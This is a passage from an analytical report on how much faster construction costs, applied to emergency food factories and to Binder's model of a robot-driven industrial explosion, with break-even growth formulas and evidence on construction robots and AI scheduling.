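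### The premium is probably too high, and the time too short

García Martínez and colleagues add the labour premium to the cost of the whole plant to allow for labour shortages. That includes steel and machinery, which cost the same whichever shift installs them. Throup and colleagues do the same, and acknowledge that labour is usually less than half of a plant's capital cost. If the premium applied only to labour, and labour were half the cost, the whole plant would cost about 24% more, or $406 million in total. With the 35% labour share in Zarenski's overtime example, it would cost about 16% more. Extending the cost curve from California's road contracts to the same cut in time gives a premium of about 17%, though few road contractors offered to go that fast, and road work doesn't involve installing bioreactors.

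The 27-week estimate looks too optimistic because, like Zarenski's overtime estimate, it is based on the assumption that labour determines how long the whole project takes. But the plant also needs bioreactors, centrifuges, spray dryers and a unit that separates oxygen from air. If the slowest item took 45 weeks to arrive and 7 to install, the plant would take a year, however many crews the builder hired.

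Even the normal 87 weeks is a rough estimate. It comes from a curve relating construction time to cost, fitted mainly to British factories. After Throup and colleagues removed some outliers, the curve explained about half of the variation.

Both studies also allow only four weeks to organise the work and finish the design, which Throup and colleagues say would normally take a year. They point to manufacturers who switched to hand sanitiser, masks and ventilators early in the COVID-19 pandemic, although the more complex products took up to 12 weeks. The four-week assumption saves 48 weeks, nearly as many as the night shifts do. Merrow blames this kind of haste for failed megaprojects. García Martínez and colleagues describe their plans as an early concept, not detailed enough to build from, and recommend preparing a standard design before any disaster.

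### When normal building catches up

García Martínez and colleagues find that building factories around the clock produces food much sooner, but that building at normal speed eventually produces more. The budget is fixed, and each plant built at normal speed costs about a third less, so the world can start more of them every year.

They don't say when this happens, but a rough calculation puts it at just over four years. Suppose the world spends its budget at a steady rate, pays for each plant when work starts, and gets full output as soon as construction ends. The number of plants open after t weeks is proportional to (t − 27)/481 for round-the-clock building and (t − 87)/329 for normal building. The two are equal at about 215 weeks.

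| Weeks after work starts | Plants open, built around the clock | Plants open, built normally |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 490 | 0 |
| 104 | 1,510 | 490 |
| 156 | 2,520 | 1,970 |
| 208 | 3,540 | 3,460 |
| 260 | 4,560 | 4,940 |
| 312 | 5,570 | 6,430 |

This simple version ignores the start-up period and the waves of construction in García Martínez and colleagues' model. In each wave, builders start a batch of plants together and spend the whole budget on it until it opens. Waves help normal building because builders pay for a slow plant gradually instead of all at the start. With waves and start-up included, normal building first takes the lead about 113 weeks after the disaster, when its first batch of nearly 2,500 plants reaches full output. Round-the-clock building then regains the lead, but normal building is ahead for good from about week 178.

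The date also depends on the premium. In the simple version, with a premium of 24%, normal building wouldn't catch up until about 340 weeks, which is longer than the six years García Martínez and colleagues expect the plants to run. If late equipment stretched the crash build to a year and the premium stayed at 46%, normal building would catch up sooner, after about 163 weeks.

The $489 billion cap does not distinguish between shortages of different resources, which affect when normal building catches up with crash building. A crash-built plant uses about a third more labour, so if labour is the real limit, normal building catches up at about 260 weeks. If the limit is the supply of bioreactors, normal building would never catch up, because both kinds of plant use the same number and the world could build no more plants by going slowly.

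In this emergency, early food is worth far more than a larger supply four years later. By the time the first plant built at normal speed opened, the plants built around the clock would have made enough to meet the world's protein needs for two to four months. A government with more time, or with large food stocks, might reasonably choose the cheaper plants.

The budget matters even more than the pace on each site. Under the cap, meeting all of humanity's calorie needs this way would take about ten years. With unlimited money and no bottlenecks, a single round of building around the clock would do it in about 13 months for $6.1 trillion, while building at the normal pace would take 27 months and cost $4.1 trillion. Nobody could live on the powder alone, so García Martínez and colleagues recommend building only enough plants to supply protein. The world spends about $12 trillion a year on construction,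 so the money exists, but most builders have never installed a bioreactor.

### What the model leaves out

García Martínez and colleagues find enough natural gas and ammonia for the protein target, but they don't model equipment supply separately. Each plant would preferably have five to ten bioreactors, so the first crash wave of about 530 plants would need some 2,600 to 5,300 bioreactors within months. As with transformers, the factories that make bioreactors would have to expand first. In the hydrogen study, the coal-based version of the process would need 2,400 to 3,900 gasification units to supply the world's protein, when only about 700 existed.

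One way around the shortage is to use existing equipment. Throup and colleagues estimate that pulp and paper mills contain 85% of what a sugar plant needs, measured by cost. Builders working around the clock could convert a mill in 19 weeks, compared with 28 for a new plant, at about a fifth of the capital cost per tonne of sugar. These times come from the same curve as before, which may not suit conversions. The number of mills also limits how many plants can be built this way. Conversion would help less with methane plants, since few existing factories have suitable reactors.

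There is also little time to train the builders. If a protein plant needed as many builders per shift as the sugar plant, working around the clock would take about 7,200 people per site, or 3.8 million for the first wave. Throup and colleagues cite American women who entered factories in 1918 and, after five to six months' training, produced 75% as much as the skilled workers before them. But the whole build takes only 27 weeks, so people who started training on the first day would be ready at about the time the first plants opened.

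In the model, every plant also works properly after 22 weeks of start-up. Merrow found that 63% of industrial projects under $500 million, the size of these plants, succeeded. Many of the failures were only late or over budget, but a plant that produced half of what its designers promised would be a serious loss in a famine. A fault in the shared design, like the Liberty ships' square hatch corners, would be worse. Building fast could reveal such a fault earlier in the programme, since crews would have started about 1,060 plants by the time the first wave reached full output. At the normal pace, they would have finished nearly 2,500 before any of them made food. Either programme would be safer if it began with a few trial plants, and Throup and colleagues recommend pilot projects to measure the true cost and time of building this way.

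The last omission matters most for an industrial explosion. These factories make food, so opening one early doesn't help build the next, and the budget is still $489 billion in the fifth year. If the factories made machines for building more factories, the early ones would add to the budget, and building at normal speed might never catch up.

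## Models of a fully automated industrial expansion

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if its factories made more factories, using US government data on what industries buy from each other. Binder assumes that robots and AI do all the work, but otherwise keeps the production methods of 2017. Without construction delays, he estimates a maximum growth rate of about 0.79 a year, which doubles output every ten and a half months. Delays lower the rate, but his model includes no extra cost for building faster, so we have to add this crash premium to estimate its effect.

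### How Binder finds the maximum rate

Suppose a single industry makes all its own inputs. Its plant is worth $75 and produces $100 of goods a year. The industry uses $40 of goods as materials and $10 to replace worn-out equipment. If it turns the other $50 into more plant, it grows at 50/75, or 0.67 a year. Now suppose it runs the same plant for twice as many hours. Output rises to $200 and materials to $80. If equipment wears out with age rather than use, replacing it still takes $10. That leaves $110 to reinvest, so the growth rate rises to 110/75, or 1.47 a year.

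Binder does the same for 398 industries at once. Let x be the list of what each industry produces in a year. For each dollar of output, the table A gives the materials an industry uses, B the buildings and equipment it needs, and D the replacements for what wears out. If all industries grow at the same rate g and nobody consumes anything, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The left side is total production, and the right side is the production used for materials, replacements and new capital. Only one growth rate allows every industry to have positive output, and it is the fastest the economy can sustain.

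The solution also gives the mix of industries that can grow this fast. In that mix, construction makes up 19.5% of output, compared with 4.7% today, and machinery makes up 17.1%, compared with 1.1%. Today's economy makes far too many consumer goods and services to grow at the maximum rate straight away.

Robots and computers replace the workers. In Binder's central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and does the physical work of about four full-time employees, while data centres do the cognitive work. Paying for both lowers the growth rate only from 0.85 to 0.79. If both cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.46.

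All three rates assume factories run around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, with normal stops for maintenance. Binder also calculates rates for today's working hours and for a theoretical limit at which no machine ever stops. Each row of the table adds one assumption.

| Assumption added | Today's hours | Emergency hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
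| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and energy cost more | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New capital takes time to build | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, so its output would double in 9 to 14 months if it consumed nothing. The consumption row is only an illustration, because nobody knows how much such an economy would save.

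The result isn't specific to the United States. Using coarser tables, free labour and today's hours, Binder gets 0.54 for the US and between 0.39 and 0.68 for 15 other rich countries. Binder excludes Britain and Ireland because of problems with their data.

### What construction delays do

A delay of length L before capital comes into use has the same effect on growth as making that capital e^(gL) times as expensive, where g is the growth rate. Binder raises the cost of each kind of capital by this factor and calculates the new growth rate. A lower growth rate reduces the factor, so he repeats the calculation until the growth rate stops changing.

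These are some of the results with emergency hours, paid robots and no extra cost for mining or energy:

| Average wait for equipment | No wait for structures | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| About 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Each wait is an average over all the materials in a building and equals about half the construction time, so the six-month column describes buildings that take a year to build. He cites Tesla's 168 days in Shanghai as current best practice, although that plant took almost a year from breaking ground to its first deliveries. With a five-week wait for equipment, using the longer time lowers the growth rate from 0.70 to 0.66, so the mistake would make little difference.

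Binder has since quoted 0.63 for a six-month wait for structures and a five-week wait for equipment, but the published table gives 0.66 for that combination. The table gives 0.63 when the wait for equipment is three months.

He later gave each industry its own delays, including time to commission plants such as refineries and smelters, and got 0.68. This is higher than 0.63 or 0.66 because he also assumed faster building. In this scenario, nobody waits for permits, robot crews work around the clock, and each job takes only as long as the fastest examples today. The scenario also leaves out queues, so a large transformer counts as three months of manufacturing even though buyers today wait years for one.

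Delays slow growth more at the start, while the economy is still changing its mix of industries. Binder finds that energy production could double in 2.4 years with emergency hours and no delays. The doubling takes 4.1 years if all new capital takes half a year to come into use, and 5.6 years if it takes a full year. Each month of delay postpones the first doubling by about three months, because the economy has to build machines to make the machines that go into power stations.

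In all of these calculations, a factory needs the same amount of steel, machinery and robot time no matter how fast it is built. Cutting the average wait for structures from two years to three months therefore raises growth from 0.48 to 0.70 without requiring more inputs. Longer working hours carry no penalty either. In the limiting case, a crane that worked 40 hours a week works 168 and gets 4.2 times as much done, with none of the losses that Hanna measured on night shifts. Robots might avoid most of those losses, but Binder assumes this rather than estimating it.

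### Faster methods and cheaper energy

The methods of 2017 suit an economy with expensive workers and low interest rates, so Binder also calculates growth rates for an automated economy that chooses methods better suited to it. Getting rid of offices, driver's cabs, payroll departments and other things that only human workers need raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. He then assumes that plants perform closer to the standard of the best ones, that buildings and machines are cheaper and less durable, and that more robots replace specialised equipment. With all of these changes, the rate reaches 1.28 to 1.41. Adding methods from American tables going back to 1947 raises it to between 1.69 and 1.84. His central range is 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

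These cases keep the short delays of the 0.68 scenario, so they also assume that building faster costs nothing extra. They are less certain than the earlier figures because Binder had the AI model Claude estimate how much cheaper each kind of capital could be made, without measurements to check the estimates.

Less durable buildings could lower the cost of building fast, though. At a growth rate of 1.28, a factory that lasts three years is worth 98% as much as one that lasts forever, because later output counts for little. Its owner could house the machines in fabric structures like Meta's. If these cost less than a permanent building, the crash premium on the building would be negative.

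None of these calculations includes research. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that standard growth models predict accelerating growth once AI automates labour, because a larger economy also produces more ideas, which make it more productive. But it cautions that growth may have other bottlenecks. If growth did accelerate, saving a week of construction would become more valuable each year.

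Binder's study of energy goes furthest in this direction. He designs a solar power system from thin plastic film, aluminium lines and iron-air batteries, with every part made to last only a year. Including storage and 1,000 km of transmission, the system takes about ten days to produce the energy needed to make another like it. After adding the factories that make the parts and the time to build them, he gets a maximum growth rate of 16 a year, or a doubling time of 16 days.

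At that rate, a one-day delay is equivalent to a 4.5% increase in price, compared with only 0.2% at a growth rate of 0.79. Most manufacturing steps take a day or less, so a few days in transit or storage between steps would add more delay than the processing itself. Some steps can't go much faster at any price. Refining copper electrically takes about a week, and crews have to heat a new smelter slowly over one to two weeks so its lining doesn't crack.

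The 16-day figure is an upper limit for energy production, and it depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale. It isn't a forecast for the whole economy, which also needs robots, vehicles and chips, whose supply chains are much longer. With today's solar panels and methods, a fully electric economy would grow at a rate of only 0.48 a year before accounting for delays, even without the things only human workers need.

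### Forethought's three stages

In Forethought's note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a similar doubling time of about a year for the stage when robots have replaced human labour. Binder's first calculations describe the same stage. His energy study falls somewhere between that stage and Davidson and Hadshar's last one, which involves very small machines.

Forethought also describes an earlier stage, which Binder leaves out, in which AI directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar think this alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. That would be a continuous growth rate of 0.77 a year over three years, or 0.46 over five, and either would make time very valuable while people were still doing the building. The losses from overtime, crowding and night shifts would apply in full, and factories couldn't increase the supply of electricians. Under the food factory study's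 assumptions, round-the-clock building needs about a third more labour hours per plant, so an economy short of workers could use it on only some of its sites.

### Adding a price for speed

The calculation below is simplified, and neither Binder nor Forethought makes it. It starts from a formula that Binder uses to explain delays:

g = a·e^(−gL)

Here a is the growth rate the economy would have if factories appeared instantly, and L is the wait between paying for a factory and using it. The actual growth rate, g, is close to a if L is short, but if L is long, increasing a raises g only a little, because most of the economy's capital is under construction at any given time.

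Suppose builders can shorten the wait to L′ by paying c times as much per factory. Each dollar then buys only 1/c as much capacity, so the formula becomes

g = (a/c)·e^(−gL′)

Crashing speeds up growth if the time it saves is worth more than it costs, which means e^(g(L−L′)) has to be greater than c. Taking logarithms gives the break-even growth rate:

g = ln(c)/(L − L′)

For the food factories, building around the clock shortens construction from 87 weeks to 27 and raises the cost by 47%. That figure is a premium for labour, which ALLFED's researchers apply to the cost of the whole plant. The break-even rate is ln(1.47) divided by 60 weeks, or about 0.33 a year, so building around the clock is worth the premium in an economy that doubles in less than about two years.

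This calculation assumes the builder pays for everything on the first day. If spending is spread evenly, the average wait is half as long, so crashing shortens it by 30 weeks and the break-even rate rises to 0.67, a doubling time of about a year. If the premium applies only to labour, which is 35% of the cost, the premium falls to 16% of the total cost. The break-even rate is then 0.13 if the builder pays at the start and 0.26 if spending is even.

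The table gives the growth rates. The column without a premium follows Binder in making speed free.

| When the builder pays | a | Normal pace | Crash, no premium | Crash, 16% premium | Crash, 47% premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| All at the start | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| All at the start | 2 | 0.66 | 1.12 | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Evenly during construction | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
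| Evenly during construction | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Evenly during construction | 2 | 0.92 | 1.39 | 1.24 | 1.04 |

The rows with a = 0.8 are closest to Binder's 0.79, and the assumption of even spending is more realistic. In that case, a 47% premium for building fast isn't worth paying, because the economy grows faster when it builds at the normal pace. A 16% premium is worth paying, but the economy grows at 0.59 per year instead of the 0.67 it would reach if building fast cost nothing extra, so its output doubles in 14 months instead of about 12.

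The premium for building fast can't push growth below the rate in the normal-pace column, because builders can always build at the normal pace instead. At a = 0.8, the premium can lengthen the doubling time from about 12 months to at most 16. That limit depends on the normal build time, and would be much longer if ordinary factories took four years to build.

The formula treats all capital alike, but builders mostly pay a crash premium on structures. We can separate the two kinds of capital with a formula fitted to Binder's results:

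1/g = 0.48·e^(g·S) + 0.79·e^(g·E)

S is the average wait for structures and E the wait for equipment, both in years. The formula reproduces all 20 growth rates in his full table of delays to within 0.01. With a five-week wait for equipment and an 87-week wait for buildings, the growth rate is 0.61. Cutting the wait for buildings to 27 weeks at no extra cost would raise it to 0.70. If the faster construction makes structures 16% more expensive, the rate is 0.66. At 47% it is 0.60, almost the same as without speeding up construction. The highest premium worth paying is about 42%.

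Consumption slows growth but has less effect on the choice between a fast build and a slow one. In Binder's example, it lowers growth from 0.59 to 0.32, but new factories still earn a return of 0.59 a year. Investors would compare the premium for building fast with that return, so when people don't reinvest everything, the break-even rate applies to the return on investment rather than to growth.

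Robots could also make the premium much smaller. Binder estimates that a robot and its computing cost about 8% of the wage of the worker they replace. If building around the clock takes a third more labour but no other extra inputs, it adds only 1–2% to the cost of a robot-built factory. That would be worth paying even in an economy growing at 3% a year.

However, builders may need spare equipment, duplicate tools or a less efficient method as well as more labour, and those costs become a serious limit at very high growth rates. Even if factories appeared instantly, growth couldn't exceed a/c. For robots to double every five months, the case in which Forethought expects very large penalties, g has to be 1.66 per year. With a = 2, any premium above about 20% on all capital would make that impossible. Even when paying a large premium is the best choice available, the economy can still grow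 far more slowly than it would if building fast cost nothing extra.

### Shortages when everyone builds at once

Once growth is steady, crashing every factory at once takes about the same number of cranes as building them all at the normal pace. If each factory takes a third as long to build, only a third as many are under construction at any time, and each uses three times as many cranes. The economy needs extra cranes only to make up for the efficiency lost by building faster.

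Shortages come mainly from growth itself. An economy that doubles every year needs twice as many cranes every year, however fast it builds on each site. In Binder's steady state this causes no queues, because the crane industry grows as fast as everything else. Binder expects that before the economy reaches that state, investors will outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, raising the prices of physical goods. He thinks higher prices would bring idle factories back into use and might draw more people into factory work for a while. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

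The shortage of skilled workers for data centres is a small-scale example. PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy* reports that utilities and chip plants are competing for the same workers and driving up costs. A single data centre of 250,000 square feet can need about 1,500 skilled workers. PwC advises companies on such problems, so it has a reason to stress them.

Higher pay for the same hours of work is only a transfer, like the markup on California's road contracts. It slows growth only if workers spend the extra money instead of investing it, or if owners react by building less.

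Owners may well build less. *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (Choi and Lee, 2026) finds that the price of structures has risen in rich countries while the price of equipment has fallen, and that countries invest less in whichever has become more expensive. So cheaper machines don't guarantee cheaper buildings. Suppose structures took twice as many resources as Binder assumes, with a six-month wait for structures and a five-week wait for equipment. The fitted formula then gives a growth rate of 0.49 instead of 0.66, so output would double in 17 months instead of 13. But the historical price trend comes from an industry that still depends on human labour, so it may not hold for robot builders.

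### Could chip plants hold everything back?

Robots need chips, and chip plants are among the slowest factories to build. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip plant in the United States, argues that even capable robots and AI that could do all office work at ten times human speed would speed up chip production only a little. The engineer expects that production of the most advanced chips would then grow by 17–18% a year over the next two to three years, instead of 14%.

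The argument rests on steps that more intelligence can't speed up. A leading chip plant takes two to four years to build. It needs lithography machines to print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Assembling one takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation. Engineers then have to learn to make chips with few defects. Thousands of process steps affect one another in ways that nobody can fully simulate, so the engineers run real wafers, study the faults, adjust the process and try again. One run can take months, and getting defects low enough has usually taken one to two years.

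These are good reasons to expect long delays, but they don't support the growth forecast. The engineer calls the 20–30% improvement a guess. A plant that opens within the next two to three years is probably already under construction, so even very capable AI could do little to change output over that period. Even if the forecast is right, we can infer little from it about the following decade. The article also gives ASML's output as about 65 machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another, so we can't use it to estimate how fast supply could grow.

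Long delays by themselves allow faster growth than the engineer predicts. Suppose a chip plant takes three years to build and another year and a half to get working properly, and its owner pays for everything on the first day. With a = 0.8, the formula gives a growth rate of 0.25, or about 28% a year. An industry that received machines and buildings from the rest of the economy could grow faster than that for a while, since it wouldn't have to rely on its own output.

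Binder doubts that chips would limit growth for long, because they make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs. If the money invested in a chip plant is tied up for three years on average, a growth rate of 0.6 makes the plant about six times as expensive in effect. That is less than the tenfold increase in robot and computing costs at which he still gets a growth rate of 0.46. But his tables combine the most advanced chips with ordinary ones, and he acknowledges that the broader category could hide a bottleneck. The average also doesn't cover the first few years, when there may not be enough chips for the robots at any price.

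### Human tasks and slow institutions

If AI can't do some small part of the work, a shortage of people to do it could still limit growth. Binder replies that workers whose tasks are automated can move to the tasks that remain. If people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, that takes about five years, and he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

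This works only if people can switch to the remaining tasks quickly. If only experienced crane inspectors can do the last task, freeing accountants doesn't help until they have trained. A task that needs few people can also cause long delays. If a human inspector takes four weeks to approve each finished factory, the inspections need hardly any extra labour, but every factory sits idle during that time. At a growth rate of 0.8, this delay is equivalent to making each factory 6% more expensive.

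Waiting for permits does less harm if owners get them before they spend much, for the same reason that a year of careful planning costs little. Permits do more harm if regulators can approve only a fixed number of factories a year, because the economy then can't exceed that number even with more money or robots.

Governments may also decide that they don't want an industrial explosion. Binder expects regulation to slow it but thinks stopping it would be very hard, because a state or country that allowed robot factories would soon be much richer than its neighbours, and rivals would fear falling behind in military production. Input-output tables can't support this political prediction. A person who reposted Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder about the series, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), on a forum commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible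 but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow if its owners reinvested everything and nobody stopped them. In his illustration, ordinary saving cuts the growth rate nearly in half.

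## What the cases share, and which costs of speed AI could remove

In Binder's model, building fast costs nothing extra, while the plan for emergency food factories adds 47% for speed. On real projects with a measured or estimated premium, the premium was closer to zero than to 47%.

| Case | Time saved | Extra cost | What went wrong | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont's maintenance shutdowns | 26% | Not reported | Nothing reported | Repeated work |
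| 60-hour weeks on a 30-month building (estimate) | 20–27% | 10–14% | Tired crews, late materials | Any |
| California road contracts | About 35% | About 2% for contractors, 7–11% for the state | No clear loss of quality | Routine |
| Small schedule-driven plants | Not reported | 5% | More overruns and accidents | Not reported |
| Deepwater oil programme | Planned 30%, but the largest project was four years late | Billions over budget | Impossible date, inexperienced contractor | One-off |
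| Liberty ships, 200th compared with first ten | 84% | Labour per ship fell 63% | Cracked hulls | Repeated |
| Empire State Building, compared with Worldwide Plaza | 60% | Unknown | 5 to 14 deaths | New, with standard parts |
| Tesla's Shanghai factory, compared with Berlin | About half | Unknown | Output below plan until 2021 | Repeated product |
| Colossus 1, compared with the first quote | About 80% | Unknown | Cooling replaced after a year | Existing building |
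| Food factories (model only) | 69% of construction | 16–47% | Untested | Repeated |

Saving a fifth to two-fifths of the time seems to add 2–14% to the cost. Nobody has measured the premium for saving more than half, because nobody built the same thing slowly. The builders who saved that much time all started with something ready-made. The shipyards had one design, Tesla had a car it already knew how to make, xAI had an empty factory, and the Empire State Building's architects used standard parts. The table may exaggerate this pattern, since rushed projects that failed tend to go unrecorded.

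AI would affect the part of the premium that comes from tired workers and bad planning much more than the part that comes from waiting for concrete to harden, or for a transformer, a permit or a test result.

### Human limits

Robots would remove most of the cost of fatigue, night pay and training. They don't slow down on a sixth ten-hour day, and once one robot can do a task, its maker can copy the skill to the others. *Rapid Construction Techniques*, the article that describes the three-hour house, adds that robots could switch trades. A house under construction is usually empty, because it is night or the weekend or the next contractor is busy elsewhere. A robot that worked as a carpenter in the morning and a plumber in the afternoon wouldn't have to wait for anyone. The article estimates that 100 robots could build most houses in a day.

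Robots could build a house much faster than people do, but space might limit how many could work at once. A modern American house takes about 86.5 labour hours per 100 square feet, according to Potter, so a house of 2,000 square feet takes about 1,730 hours. Working at human speed, 100 robots would finish it in 17 hours, but each would have only 20 square feet, a tenth of what Hanna recommends for a human worker. Ten robots would each have the recommended space and would take about a week, which is still 25 to 50 times faster than the usual six to twelve months. Robots might need less room than people, but they would still have to wait for one another at doors and ladders.

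Idle robots draw no wages, but they tie up capital. Binder's robot body costs $30,000. In an economy growing at a rate of 0.8 a year, its owner forgoes about $24,000 of growth a year, or $2.70 an hour. If the robot works only a quarter of the time, that is $11 per working hour, compared with about 70 cents at an interest rate of 5%. Keeping spare robots ready for a rush job would therefore cost a builder much more in a fast-growing economy.

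Machines also wear out. A crane that works 168 hours a week instead of 40 needs an overhaul about four times as often, though it also does about four times as much work each week. Running without breaks can be harder for small machines. *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a humanoid robot on an active building site, where its motors overheated in long sessions. A seated operator controlled the robot with a headset and foot pedals, and it was slower than a person. Carrying a tool about four metres to a bin took 72 seconds, compared with 4 by hand. Rolling paint onto a sheet of paper took 149 seconds instead of 47, and a fifth of the attempts failed.

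A robot three times slower than a person could still get more done in a week by working around the clock, unless it had to keep stopping to cool down. A robot 18 times slower would get less done even if it never stopped. Ali Pour and colleagues tested only two operators, with ten trials of each task, and remote control probably caused much of the slowness, so their results are weak evidence of how fast an autonomous robot would be.

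### Robots on today's sites

Small machines that repeat one task have had the most success on building sites so far, though Thibault reports in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (2026) that this is beginning to change. In *Implications of Construction Robots for On-Site Lean Construction* (2025), Hu, Mao and colleagues compared one such machine, a plastering robot in Singapore, with manual work on ten flats. With the robot, plastering took 32 hours instead of 160, and the rate of hollow spots fell from 0.5% to 0.02%. But people still needed 20 hours to prepare the walls, and a plasterer had to do the corners and edges that the robot couldn't reach.

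Hu and colleagues report a time saving of 82%. They count preparation time for the manual method but not for the robot, because the robot can plaster one room while people prepare another. If we count it for both, the job takes 52 hours instead of 180, a saving of 71%. If plastering took a quarter of a project's time and nothing else could overlap with it, the whole project would finish about 18% sooner. Operating costs fell from 16 to 11 Singapore dollars per square metre, but that excludes the robot's price. The study also isn't independent, since its authors include employees of the contractor Kajima and the chief technology officer of a robotics company.

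Claims from the industry are often larger and harder to interpret. Tomorrow's World Today reports that a drilling robot from the toolmaker DEWALT works up to ten times faster than traditional methods and took 80 weeks off data centre construction in its pilot. A large data centre takes only about 78 to 156 weeks from planning to commissioning, so the 80 weeks are probably a total for several buildings, or drilling time that overlapped with other work. Construction Executive's *Robotics Boost Construction Efficiency* (2025) gives more modest figures for ten robots on real projects. The robots worked up to 2.3 times faster than traditional methods, and most cut rework by more than half. These results probably come from a 2022 study rather than new trials.

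Larger machines are now working without operators. Bedrock Robotics says its excavators do so on projects for the contractors Sundt and Zachry (Obando, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*). Removing the operator saves a wage, but it shortens the project only if the machine digs faster or for longer and digging is on the critical path. Contractors remain cautious, and The Robot Report's *Construction robotics finds interest, but adoption wavers, reports BuiltWorlds* (2025) describes adoption as still slow.

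Humanoids may be the wrong machines for much of this work anyway. *Toward deep automation*, an essay on AI and manufacturing, considers a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A line of 1,000 simple devices, each making one motion, could replace 1,000 general-purpose robots. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line produces 1,000 times as much per dollar. The numbers are illustrative, but mass production already works this way. Designing so many specialized machines is the slow part, and the essay predicts that AI will take over that job.

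An economy that needed thousands of identical pumps or wall panels could make them on such lines. But a special machine is useless while the design is changing, so general-purpose robots might still be better for joining the parts on site.

### Time lost to poor planning

Researchers measure how crews spend their day by work sampling, in which an observer notes at random or fixed times what each worker is doing. Direct work means adding something to the building, such as fixing a pipe in place. Fetching the pipe, studying the drawing and waiting for a ladder don't usually count. Wandahl, Neve and Lerche (2021), in *What a Waste of Time*, collected 474 such measurements going back to the 1970s and found that direct work took up 43.6% of the time on average.

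The individual results vary widely, with a standard deviation of 16.5 percentage points. Civil works averaged 31% and electrical work 47%, but Wandahl and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between trades or countries. They attribute much of the uncertainty to disagreement among researchers about whether tasks such as preparing materials count as direct work.

The share of time spent on direct work can be much lower under a strict definition. Görsch, Seppänen and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Productivity*, fitted helmet cameras to 14 electricians, plumbers and ventilation installers in Finland and analysed 156 hours of video. Direct work took up 18.9% of the time, and the average activity lasted 63 seconds. Unnecessary movement made up about half of the wasteful events they counted, and waiting another 15%. Workers most often lacked materials, equipment, or work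 that another trade should already have finished.

Nuclear sites have similar problems. In a survey in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026), workers lost 2.27 hours a week waiting for instructions. That was 9% of the time they lost to causes other than rework, which implies a total of about 25 hours a week. The rest was lost to missing materials and tools, crews getting in each other's way, crowding and late inspections.

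If better planning raised direct work from 43.6% to 60% of working time, the same crew could finish in 27% less time with no overtime. DuPont saved about as much time on its shutdowns in the 1950s. This holds only if crews install as much per hour of direct work as before and labour determines how long the project takes. Direct work also can't reach 100%, because some fetching and preparation is unavoidable.

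### How much rework costs

Estimates of rework range from under 1% of a project's cost to 20%, mainly because researchers count different things. Love, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Costs of Rework*, used an Australian contractor's records of 19,605 incidents on 346 projects. On the 98 projects with complete cost data, rework averaged only 0.39% of the contract value, but it reduced the firm's yearly profit by 28%. Just 88 incidents caused about a third of the cost, so a planner would gain most by preventing a few large mistakes.

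Contractors don't record the full cost of rework. *How much does field rework in construction actually cost* (2026), a summary from the American Society of Civil Engineers, describes newer research by Love with a contractor's quality managers. Love and the managers found that the firm's reports had missed most of the cost. The true average was 0.38% before completion and about 0.76% with later repairs, which the managers could only estimate.

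These figures cover the contractor's cost of redoing work, but not the cost of changing the design. The higher estimates usually include both. Love and colleagues cite Burati and colleagues' 1992 study of nine fast-tracked industrial projects, where redesign, repair and replacement came to 12.4% of total cost. Design changes, errors and omissions caused 79% of that, or nearly 10% of total cost.

An AI system that found every design error before work began could therefore save up to 10% on a project like those nine, or about two-thirds of what overtime adds in Zarenski's example. It would save the Australian contractor far less. But the 10% includes changes that owners asked for, which better checking wouldn't prevent. The nine projects weren't compared with slower ones, so we don't know how much of their rework came from starting construction before the design was finished.

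### What AI scheduling has achieved

Most of the impressive results for AI scheduling come from companies that sell it. ALICE Technologies says that the contractor Zachry used its software to take 28 days off a highway project, and that a client of the consultancy McKinsey cut a data centre's schedule by 40%. McKinsey, which works with ALICE, claims to have sped up one project by more than 15% while saving $20 million in labour costs. If that is right, the crash premium on labour was negative. But the people who made the new schedules also reported the savings, and construction may still take longer than scheduled.

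*Integrated 4D/5D Digital-Twin Framework for Cost Estimation and Probabilistic Schedule Control* (Khoshkonesh, Mohammadagha and Ebrahimi, 2025), a university case study in Texas, found smaller gains from combining several AI tools on a mid-rise building. The tools read the specifications, tracked progress from drone photographs and suggested where to send crews. Managers adopted 75% of the suggestions. Overtime fell by 91 hours, or 6%, and estimating the building's cost took 43% less work.

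The project took 128 days, exactly the system's middle forecast. This is a sign of good forecasting, but Khoshkonesh and colleagues studied one building with no comparison project, so they couldn't measure whether it finished sooner than it would have otherwise. There is good evidence that crews lose a lot of time, but not yet much independent evidence that AI can recover it. More capable systems than the ones in Texas might do much better.

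### Waiting for concrete and furnaces

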